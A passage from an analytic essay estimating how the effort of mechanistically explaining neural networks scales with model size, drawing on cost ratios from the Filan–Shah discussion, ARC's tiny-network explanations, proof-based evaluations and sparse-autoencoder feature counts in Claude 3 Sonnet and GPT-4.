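| Sturgeon and Chan, after corrections | 1.5 trillion | 12,000 |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 38,000 |
| Li, revised version, low end | 1.5 trillion | 12,000 |
| Li, revised version, high end | 15.1 trillion | 121,000 |

Even this interval may be too narrow, because only two of the open-weight models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion. Li doesn't think the model shrank. The later versions decline to answer more often, which lowers their scores.

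The high end of the interval for GPT-5.5's size is ten times the low end. The estimated effort to explain the model therefore varies by a factor of 10 if the exponent is 1, or 100 if it is 2, not counting any error in the base.

### Pricing an explanation against a training run

Training cost became part of the debate through the question of whether developers could afford to understand their models. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan proposes that before deploying a system, developers understand its internal mechanisms well enough to tell whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He considers it an open question whether this is possible, and says he wouldn't be very excited about the approach if it were bound to be prohibitively expensive.

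Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, argued that in the best case a network divides neatly into modules and the effort of understanding it grows in proportion to its complexity. Explaining a model might then always cost the same multiple of what it cost to train. He thought it more likely that effort grows faster than this, because he didn't expect modules that people can understand to be easy to find. In that case, explanation would take up a growing share of the budget as models grew. He estimated that human work already made up more than 99% of the cost of an image classifier that people understood mechanistically.

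Even in the best case, Shah said, an AI system that people understood might cost 100 times as much as one they didn't. Filan agreed that this was probably too expensive, but suspected that the figure was too high if it came from OpenAI's research on image classifiers. Shah replied that he had "pulled a number out of nowhere", and that an estimate based on that research would be far higher. He then worked one out:

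- Researchers had spent around 10 person-years on understanding one image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, this comes to $2.5 million.
- Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost about $50.
- Dividing $2.5 million by $50 gives 50,000, so understanding the classifier cost 50,000 times as much as training it.

Shah listed some training costs that the $50 leaves out. Counting researchers' time would lower the ratio by a factor of 2 at most, because he expected computing to become the larger expense for big models. Counting the trial runs used to find good settings would lower it by another factor of 2 at most. Data collection might account for a factor of 10, though he wasn't sure how to count it. Together, these three reductions would divide the ratio by 40, leaving 1,250. He decided against using the price of a less efficient training run,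 because developers have a strong incentive to make expensive runs efficient.

The discussion stops there, but it is easy to apply the ratio to a training run that costs $100 million:

| | Ratio | Cost of explanation | Researcher-years at $250,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reductions | 50,000 | $5 trillion | 20 million |
| All reductions | 1,250 | $125 billion | 500,000 |

Olah's 1,000 auditors would need 500 years for the lower figure and 20,000 for the higher one.

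### Why the ratio misleads

Neither figure deserves much trust, partly because the 10 person-years include time spent inventing the methods. Nobody had explained an image classifier in this way before, so researchers had to work out what to look for and how to check it. They wouldn't have to repeat all of that work for the next model, as both Filan and Shah acknowledge.

Even if nine of the 10 person-years went into inventing methods and only one into applying them, the ratio would fall to 5,000, and explaining the $100 million model would still take 2 million researcher-years. The methods developed for image classifiers also weren't enough for language models. Researchers had to develop sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, and they still can't explain much of what attention does.

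The $50 is a much bigger problem, because it depends more on the price of computing than on the network. If someone had trained an identical classifier some years earlier, when this cost $5,000, the ratio would have been 500 instead of 50,000, even though the network and the work of explaining it were the same. Training gets cheaper as hardware and software improve, while researchers' salaries don't fall, so the ratio rises over time even if explaining a network gets no harder. By 2020, training an image classifier had become extremely cheap. Applying the resulting ratio to a frontier model assumes that every dollar of a $100 million run adds as much to explain as a dollar spent on a mature and heavily optimised task.

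The estimate could also be too low. Shah said the researchers were "maybe" getting close to understanding the classifier, so they hadn't finished after 10 person-years. He also expected image classifiers to be relatively easy to understand, because people know what pictures show and already have words for most of what a classifier detects. A system that is better than people at its task may use concepts nobody has thought of. Filan agreed that unfamiliar concepts would make the work harder, but he didn't think image classifiers were easy in every way. He thought planning, for example, was much more likely than image recognition to rely on crisp algorithms that people can write down.

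They also disagreed about errors in the descriptions. Shah worried that any simplified description of a network's parts leaves something out, and that the missing part could include something dangerous. Filan suggested retraining each part to behave more like its description, which would make the description more accurate without further study. This would reduce the effort considerably if it worked, but Shah guessed that it wouldn't work very well.

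### Training cost grows faster than parameter count

Multiplying $100 million by the ratio of 50,000 also assumes that effort grows in direct proportion to training cost. This is much more pessimistic than assuming that effort grows in proportion to parameter count, because training cost grows faster than parameter count.

Filan used a paper on the scaling of language models to estimate how much faster training cost grows than parameter count. In that paper, the error in a model's predictions is proportional to C to the power −0.05 when only the training budget C is limited, and to N to the power −0.08 when only the number of parameters N is limited. Filan set the two equal, while admitting that this might not be justified, and got a budget proportional to N to the power 1.6. Shah found the estimate reasonable and conceded that the effort of explaining a model could then grow more slowly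 than the cost of training it, though he doubted that it would.

Later research points to an exponent of 2. The amount of computation in a training run is proportional to the number of parameters and also to the amount of training data, as Shah explains in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* (2022), in an episode on language models from DeepMind. With D for the amount of data and k for a constant:

C = k × N × D

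If developers increase the data in step with the parameters, D is a fixed multiple of N. Writing r for this multiple gives:

C = k × N × (r × N) = k × r × N²

A model with 10 times the parameters then also trains on 10 times the data, so training it takes 100 times the computation. Effort proportional to training cost would therefore grow as the square of the parameter count, while effort proportional to parameter count would grow only as the square root of training cost.

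The difference is very large over the range of Shah's figures, because a $100 million training run costs two million times as much as a $50 one. The table starts from the same 10 researcher-years and varies how effort grows with training cost. Its last column allows for Shah's three reductions by treating the small run as if it had cost $2,000, or 40 times $50.

| Exponent on training cost | Equivalent assumption | Researcher-years, $50 run | Researcher-years, $2,000 run |
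| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Proportional to training cost | 20 million | 500,000 |
| 0.625 | Proportional to parameters, if cost grows as N to the power 1.6 | 87,000 | 8,600 |
| 0.5 | Proportional to parameters, if cost grows as N squared | 14,000 | 2,200 |

All six estimates start from the same 10 researcher-years, and they range from about 2,000 to 20 million. None of the exponents comes from measurements of how long explanations take. Someone who thinks, as Shah did, that effort grows faster than the number of parameters might still prefer the top row, but would need to justify the square in particular. Training cost already grows with the square of the parameter count, so giving it an exponent of 1 is not a neutral choice.

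Parameter count and training cost don't move together as closely as the formula suggests. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it costs much less to train than an ordinary model with the same total. It therefore counts as a larger model when size is measured by total parameters rather than by training cost.

Developers can also train the same network on more data. Using 10 times as much data makes training cost 10 times as much and leaves the parameter count unchanged, but the network is unlikely to take 10 times as long to explain. According to research that Li cites, language models memorise their training data until their capacity is full, and only then begin to generalise. Past that point, extra training might replace many memorised cases with a few general rules, so the more expensive network could even be easier to explain.

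## What do attempts to explain tiny models completely show?

Researchers have come close to explaining a few networks completely, all of them thousands of times smaller than GPT-2 small. No one has come this close with any other network, so these few are the best evidence on how the effort to explain a whole model grows with its size.

The most useful set of tiny models is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* (January 2026), which contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it put serious effort into has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it.

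### Two tests of an explanation

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, the answer is the third position. These networks are recurrent, which means they read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons, the hidden state, after each. An update multiplies the old hidden state and the new number by learned weights, adds the results, and replaces any negative values with zero. After the last number, the network scores each position and picks the highest-scoring one.

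For ARC, explaining such a network means working out its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples and counting the right answers. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate and judges it in two ways.

One test of an explanation is whether it estimates a network's accuracy at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 1,000 random lists will typically give a figure within about 0.7 percentage points of that. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many lists.

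The other is surprise accounting, which ARC described in 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits. A fact with a 1 in 2 chance of being true counts as one bit, and a fact with a 1 in 1,024 chance counts as ten. The total is the surprise in the facts the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. Bits can also measure how selective training was in choosing one set of weights from the vast number possible. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than that number of bits. If it is larger, the explanation still leaves some effects of training as coincidences.

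### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks ARC analysed in detail has two hidden neurons and reads lists of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller number. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 lists.

A version that ARC built by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1, shows how the network does this by subtracting one number from the other. Given the list 3, 5, its hidden state is (3, 0) after the first number. After the second, one neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2 and the other computes 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes zero. The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

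The trained network's weights are less tidy. But each neuron is either on or off, and for all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern, the network follows a simple linear formula. On a graph with the two inputs as axes, these patterns form wedges that meet at the origin. ARC checked six wedges. In four of them, the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the two numbers using weights that differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

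The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights linking the hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for which number has the larger weight in each of the four easy regions.
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The network passes both tests. The total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly how selective training had to be. The estimate also took only a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to be as accurate.

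### Why checking every region stops working

Each hidden neuron can be on or off at each step, so a network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers has at most 2^(d × n) on/off patterns. It has only d × (1 + d + n) parameters, because it reuses the same weights at every step.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | List length | Maximum number of patterns | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 99.99% |
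| 32 | 4 | 3 | 4,096 | 98.5% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | about 10^48 | 95.3% |

Most of these patterns never occur, so the smallest network has six regions to check instead of 16. But the number of regions still grows exponentially with depth, which for a recurrent network is the number of steps. From the first row to the last, the number of parameters increases by a factor of 43 and the maximum number of patterns by a factor of about 10^47.

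An explanation with that many regions fails both tests. Checking every region takes far longer than sampling. Even at one bit per region, the surprise soon exceeds the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most that training could have selected. At 32 bits per weight, the 432-parameter network fits in 13,824 bits, so an explanation with billions of separate checks would be far longer than the network itself.

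ARC got past this problem for the 32-parameter network by finding approximate symmetries, which let one check replace several. It produced two estimates that use different amounts of computation and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that the network passes the surprise test.

### The 432-parameter network

For the larger network, ARC looked for features instead. It found that neuron 2 holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and that neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Three other neurons also compare the latest number with a maximum, but two of them leave out one earlier number when taking the maximum. This is a sensible way to do the task, because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 5, the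 maximum is 5 if the 9 is left out, but is still 9 if the 3 or the 5 is left out.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. That doesn't explain the trained network, and explaining it has turned out to be much harder than finding a good method for the task. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of its neurons to those in the handmade version. The descriptions of the five neurons are also only approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how much the errors matter.

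ARC challenged other researchers to produce an estimate for the network that matches sampling, and said it would consider this a major breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo models. Several readers tried. One found a simple formula that explains 99.2% of the variation in the activity of four neurons, and described it in a comment on the post, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. The reader called this far from complete because it left out ten other neurons and didn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

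Another reader in the same comment thread found that the hidden state moves in a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the angle it reaches indicates the position. Someone replied asking for an accuracy estimate based on this, with the correlations derived from the weights rather than observed. The reader then reduced the network to linear steps, but with a separate formula for every pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy. No complete solution seems to have appeared by December 2026.

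ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of a feed-forward network with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. One of ARC's two tests is therefore easier to pass for a network with about 328,000 random parameters than for one with 432 trained parameters. This is strong evidence against using raw parameter count as the scaling variable, at least by this standard. Networks seem to be hard to explain because of the structure they learn, and ARC's method relies on there being no such structure.

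The paper behind that result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always match any other method, given a record of how training chose the weights. If the conjecture is wrong, some trained networks may have no explanation that ARC would accept, and failing to find one would be weak evidence about the effort required. A researcher at ARC wrote in June 2026 that the group didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding learned structure and using it in an estimate. The researcher added that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

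### An explanation that needed revising twice

The failure to explain a 432-parameter network is at least obvious. Researchers can also mistakenly believe they have explained a network, as happened with networks that learn to combine rearrangements.

The network takes two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and outputs the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. This is an example of a group operation. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians understand it thoroughly. The main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Multiplying together the weights that act in sequence before the hidden layer leaves about 46,000 weights in total.

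Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gets the answer from the product. They had good evidence for this, as their method predicted 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing sets of neurons with the matrix entries those neurons were supposed to compute reduced the network's error by 70%. They found similar results for seven mathematical groups and two network designs.

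Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found that neurons respond to sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to position 5. Over 99% of neurons in the 228 networks they trained showed some version of this pattern. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They tested their account by altering the networks. Swapping the weights for the two inputs, for example, reduced accuracy to about 1%. They wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the network, but also that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in such conclusions, even in so simple a setting.

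A year later, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't worked out how the neurons combine. They repeated the alterations on a network for which the coset explanation can't be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before, so those tests couldn't distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

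Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, turning each explanation into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Their own explanation describes an idealised network so symmetrical that checking one input is as good as checking all 14,400. The proof then limits how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. It ran about three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and many of those networks did not fit the explanation. The proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

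After three papers, researchers claim to understand about half of the networks they trained on one toy task. An extrapolation from the effort behind the first paper would have been too low, because that paper's explanation was unfinished. None of the papers reports hours, so we can't say how much too low. Explanations of the known circuits in GPT-2 small may also be incomplete, since much of the evidence for them comes from similar alterations.

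### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a project that ARC funded, introduced the idea of testing explanations with proofs. Trying every input proves a network's accuracy exactly without any understanding, but the proof is very long. Someone who understands the network should be able to write a shorter proof by skipping most of the inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that testing with proofs makes it possible to score an explanation from any source on both accuracy and simplicity.

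Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with one attention head, no feed-forward network, and 8,320 parameters. They are right 99.92% of the time on average, and they all work in much the same way. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the head copies what it attends to.

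Many researchers would stop at that one-sentence explanation, but Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that use it to different degrees. The table shows four of them, with the guaranteed accuracy averaged over all 151 models. The last column gives the number of free values that each proof's assumptions leave unexplained.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
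| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Split the model into its three paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention weights | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

A little understanding of the model let the researchers show that checking lists with at most three different numbers is enough to cover all the others. The second proof therefore needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs shorter than the second guarantee much less.

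The guarantees get worse because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume these do as much harm as possible. When several matrices act one after another, these worst-case errors multiply, and the theoretical error can be orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Their models have only one layer, so the problem could be much worse in a model with dozens.

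Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a weak guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, since whoever wrote the proof may have been too pessimistic. For example, the coset explanation was partly right even though it provided no guarantee.

### What can an extrapolation take from this?

The effort of explaining a network to ARC's standard can rise steeply within a few hundred parameters. Checking regions worked at 10 parameters, worked at 32 only by using symmetries, and was infeasible at 432. Nobody has found a method to replace it.

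These two networks are not enough to estimate an exponent relating effort to parameter count. The 432-parameter network has 13.5 times as many parameters as the 32-parameter one. If explaining it eventually takes 10 times the effort, the exponent is about 0.9, and if it takes 100 times the effort, about 1.8. Extrapolated from 432 parameters to a trillion, those two exponents give answers that differ by a factor of about 200 million. ARC hasn't published the hours it spent on either network and hasn't finished explaining the larger one. The larger network also has more neurons and takes more steps, so the effects of width and depth can't be separated.

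We also learn little from these results about looser standards of understanding. The transformer that picks the largest of four numbers is easy to explain by the standard that researchers usually apply to GPT-2 small. An attribution graph can be useful even though it doesn't predict how often the model is right. ARC's main goal is an algorithm that produces estimates automatically, rather than explanations for people to read. If ARC finds one, explaining a larger model might take mostly computing time.

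Large language models can easily do the tasks AlgZoo models do, and ARC argues from this that fully understanding AlgZoo models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. This doesn't quite follow, because a language model has more room and might find the second-largest number in a different, tidier way. The 432-parameter network may be hard to understand because it is so small. It has 16 hidden neurons, while ARC's handmade network uses 22 to represent all its features separately, and one of the readers found that removing almost anything from the trained network badly hurt its accuracy.

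The observations behind Olah's and Cammarata's optimism partly support this. However, the clean-up of InceptionV1's last layer came from better design rather than greater size, so it doesn't show that making a network larger makes it easier to understand. Training networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons on the same ten-number lists, then comparing how easy they are to explain, would be a more direct test.

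Even if large models do have cleaner parts, they may still be hard to explain. Nearly all the neurons in the rearrangement networks followed a clear pattern, yet two teams failed to work out how those neurons produced the answer. Cleaner neurons or features should make each one easier to describe, but researchers would still have to find out how they combine, and a large model has far more parts and many more layers in which to combine them.

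## How many features does a large model have?

Nobody has a complete count of the features in any large language model. Published figures range from millions to trillions, and there may be no true number. An extrapolation only requires the rate at which the number of features grows with model size, which is easier to estimate than the total.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The most detailed evidence comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the activations halfway through the model. They chose the size of each autoencoder's dictionary in advance, so the sizes don't measure how many features Sonnet has. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

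| Dictionary size | Dead | Live features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* reports "over 30 million features" for Sonnet, a count that includes dead ones. A few of the dead features may work after all, because a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would usually look dead in a sample of 10 million. But Templeton and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the number of dead features, which suggests that most are wasted.

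Twelve million live features don't fully describe even this one layer. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active in each dictionary, and they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Templeton and colleagues also looked for concepts missing from their dictionaries. They prompted Sonnet with a concept's name, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each feature responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

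OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 at about the same time. When researchers passed GPT-4's activations through it, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computation. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a full map of a frontier model may need "billions or trillions" of features. Amodei guesses that "even a small model" has a billion or more concepts. Neither figure comes with a calculation, so both are best read as experts' impressions of how much existing dictionaries leave out.

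### The frequency rule

Whether a dictionary includes a concept depends mainly on how often the concept comes up. Chemical elements that people write about a lot almost always have a feature in Sonnet's dictionaries, while obscure ones don't. Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. For each dictionary, they found the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature. This was always slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

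live features needed ≈ 1 ÷ frequency of the concept

The largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, is likely to have features for concepts that appear more than once in 12 million tokens. If a concept appears only once in a billion tokens, a dictionary needs about a billion live features before it is likely to have a feature for that concept alone.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible reason. In many collections, including the words of a language, the millionth most common item is about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. This pattern is called Zipf's law. If concepts follow it, and a dictionary picks up the most common ones first, a dictionary ten times as large will include concepts ten times rarer.

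The rule gives a total only once someone decides how rare a concept can be and still count. The training data limits how rare the concepts a model learns can be. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and learns a concept only if it comes up at least 1,000 times. The rarest concepts it learns then come up once in 15 billion tokens, so a complete dictionary would need about 15 billion live features. If 100 occurrences are enough, it would need 150 billion. The thresholds are invented, but the results show that OpenAI's "billions or trillions" is not an outlandish range.

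The rule is uncertain for three reasons. The dictionaries that support it have between 1 and 12 million live features, so applying it to a billion means extrapolating about 80-fold. The test used concepts with one-word names and counted how often those words appeared, which overcounts an element like lead because "lead" is also a verb. It also isn't clear whether a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the dictionary's matters, because Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text much like Sonnet's own, and a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the dictionary's data is what matters, researchers could find rare features with a smaller dictionary by training it on text about the subject they are studying.

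A model may represent a concept that has no feature of its own in the dictionary by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could pick out with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Sonnet may represent the 40% of London boroughs missing from the dictionary in a similar way. If so, the dictionary is more complete than the test suggests, and the model has fewer features than the frequency rule implies.

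### Three estimates for one model

Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's size. In the discussion beneath Aizi (2024), *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that it was close to a Llama model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. That model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, which is called its width. Commenters then estimated how many features a model like this might have, in three ways:

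- Width squared: theory and experiments suggest that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of its width. Squaring 8,192 gives 67 million features.
- Parameters divided by width: describing one feature's direction takes 8,192 numbers. If a complete dictionary needs about as many parameters as the model itself, it has room for 70 billion ÷ 8,192, or 8.5 million features.
- Memorised information: suppose that the model has memorised 6 billion bits and each feature accounts for 12 of them. That makes 500 million features.

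The estimate of 8.5 million looks too low. A sparse autoencoder stores two directions per feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back, which would reduce the estimate to 4.3 million. Sonnet's largest dictionary has more live features than that in a single layer, and it still lacks features for many London boroughs. This comparison isn't conclusive, since Sonnet could be larger than the commenter guessed and some of the dictionary's features could be near-duplicates.

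The estimate of 500 million depends on two guesses. The first is 12 bits, which is enough to identify which of 4,096 towns someone comes from. The commenter thought this might be a little optimistic. The second is 6 billion memorised bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. Another commenter considered this reasonable and perhaps slightly high.

Newer measurements of how much models can memorise are far higher. VentureBeat's *How much information do LLMs really memorize* describes experiments in which Morris and colleagues, from Meta, Google, Nvidia and Cornell, trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters until they could memorise nothing more. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold 252 billion bits. At 12 bits per feature, that is enough for 21 billion features, 42 times the forum's estimate.

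This is an upper limit, because a useful model can't use all its capacity for memorised facts. If they took up a tenth of its capacity, the estimate would be 2.1 billion. The model is also almost 50 times as large as any that Morris and colleagues tested. Still, if every memorised fact has its own feature, the measurement suggests that hundreds of millions of features is a modest guess.

Applying the same methods to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters, width 768) shows how fast each count grows. The last column gives the power of parameter count that would produce the same growth.

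| Method | GPT-2 small | 70-billion-parameter model | Growth | Exponent on parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters ÷ width | 162,000 | 8.5 million | 53 times | 0.63 |
| Width squared | 590,000 | 67 million | 114 times | 0.75 |
| Memorised bits ÷ 12, forum's guess | 890,000 | 500 million | 563 times | 1 |
| Memorised bits ÷ 12, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 37 million | 21 billion | 563 times | 1 |

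The estimates of the number of features in the large model differ by a factor of about 2,500, but the growth rates differ only by a factor of 11. An extrapolation from GPT-2 small depends on the growth rate. If explaining GPT-2 small took 10 researcher-years and every feature took the same effort, the large model would take between 530 and 5,600 researcher-years. The total number of features matters much more to someone who estimates the effort by multiplying that total by the effort per feature.

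Most of these methods also give an exponent of at most 1 on parameter count. This is a reason to doubt estimates in which effort grows with the square of parameter count, unless larger models also have features that are much harder to explain.

### Why computing with features takes more room than storing them

Superposition allows far more directions than the square of the width, so the commenter's appeal to that number may seem odd. Two directions have an overlap of 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. A space with 8,192 dimensions has room for more than 700 million directions if no two may overlap by more than 0.1, and more than 10^35 if the limit is 0.2. Directions chosen at random are enough to achieve this, so a model will not run out of them.

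But a model also has to compute with its features, which means turning some into others, and its parameters have to encode which ones. Suppose that each of m features in one layer activates exactly one of m features in the next, with no pattern to the pairs. Picking one partner out of m takes log2(m) bits, so the whole list takes about m times as much:

m × log2(m) ≤ bits that the parameters can hold

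A single table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has 67 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 242 million bits, enough for about 10 million connections between pairs of features. This limit grows slightly more slowly than the square of the width. If the whole 70-billion-parameter model held only these connections, it would have room for 7.7 billion of them, at 33 bits each. If every feature depended on a combination of two others, the model would have room for about 4 billion features.

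These limits apply only to connections without a pattern. A model that follows a rule, such as one for adding any two numbers, can connect many more features with the same number of bits. But someone who understood the rule could explain all those features together, so the extra ones would add little effort. The limit on unpatterned connections may therefore be more useful for estimating effort.

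Interference also limits how many features a model can use at once. When a later part of the model reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. If k features are active at equal strength in random directions, this noise is typically √(k ÷ width) times the size of the feature itself. At a width of 8,192, that ratio is 0.19 with 300 active features and 0.06 with 30.

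*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that this noise would be too great if a model used superposition everywhere. Linsefors expects superposition in the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, where space is limited, but not among the neurons of the feed-forward networks. The effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit to the model. She also cites a Goodfire method that splits a network's parameters into subcomponents. It found fewer working subcomponents in the feed-forward networks than there were neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

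### One San Francisco feature, or eleven?

All these estimates depend on there being a definite number of features to find. That may not be true, because a concept with one feature in a small dictionary can have several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones.

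In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries for those neurons with between 512 and 131,072 features, and chose one with 4,096 for detailed study. They left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also discuss the possibility that there is no correct number of features. Alternatively, there could be a true number, with smaller dictionaries showing the same features at a coarser resolution.

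Splitting could easily exaggerate the count. Suppose a model represents dates with 43 features, 12 for the months and 31 for the days. A dictionary with enough room could instead give each of the 366 dates its own feature, since it could then describe any date with one active feature instead of two. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every passage of text in its training data, which would explain nothing.

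A larger dictionary adds features for new concepts as well as splitting old features into finer ones. Around the San Francisco feature, for example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. There is no published figure for how much of the growth comes from splitting. The San Francisco feature is poor evidence of how common splitting is, because it is a single example that researchers chose to illustrate splitting. If it were typical, splitting would account for nearly all the extra features, since the San Francisco features increased 11-fold between the smallest dictionary and the largest, as did the number of live features overall.

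Dictionaries of different sizes may not find the same features. Aizi checked 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest dictionary and found matches for only 7 among those listed from the largest. The gap may not mean much, because Anthropic never claimed to list every such feature. A commenter was 80% confident that searching the whole of the largest dictionary would turn up some of the missing features, and Aizi accepted that the lists could be incomplete.

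Splitting adds less effort than the increase in feature count suggests, because a researcher who understands the general San Francisco feature presumably needs less time for each of its eleven successors than for an unrelated feature. If the successors took no extra time at all, the relevant count would be the number of families of related features, which could grow much more slowly than the number of features. That would be consistent with an exponent well below 1, but nobody has measured how much time researchers save when features are related in this way.

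### Counting neurons instead

If researchers could explain a model neuron by neuron, they would not have to decide how finely to divide concepts into features, because the number of neurons is known. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.3 million in total. That is 62 times as many as GPT-2 small, which means that between these two models the number of neurons grows as the parameter count raised to the power 0.65.

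In 2024, using neurons in place of features looked hopeless. Templeton and colleagues compared 50 random neurons from Sonnet with 50 random features and found the neurons much harder to interpret, since they typically responded to several unrelated things. They also found that for 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Aizi replied that 0.3 is very high even for the best match among so many neurons, since correlations between unrelated random signals in his simulation stayed below 0.02. So features and neurons do seem to be related, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

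Evidence from 2026 suggests that more neurons can be interpreted than earlier work found. Cammarata, whose essay disputes the usual case for superposition, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function and 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference comes partly from newer models and partly from better tools.

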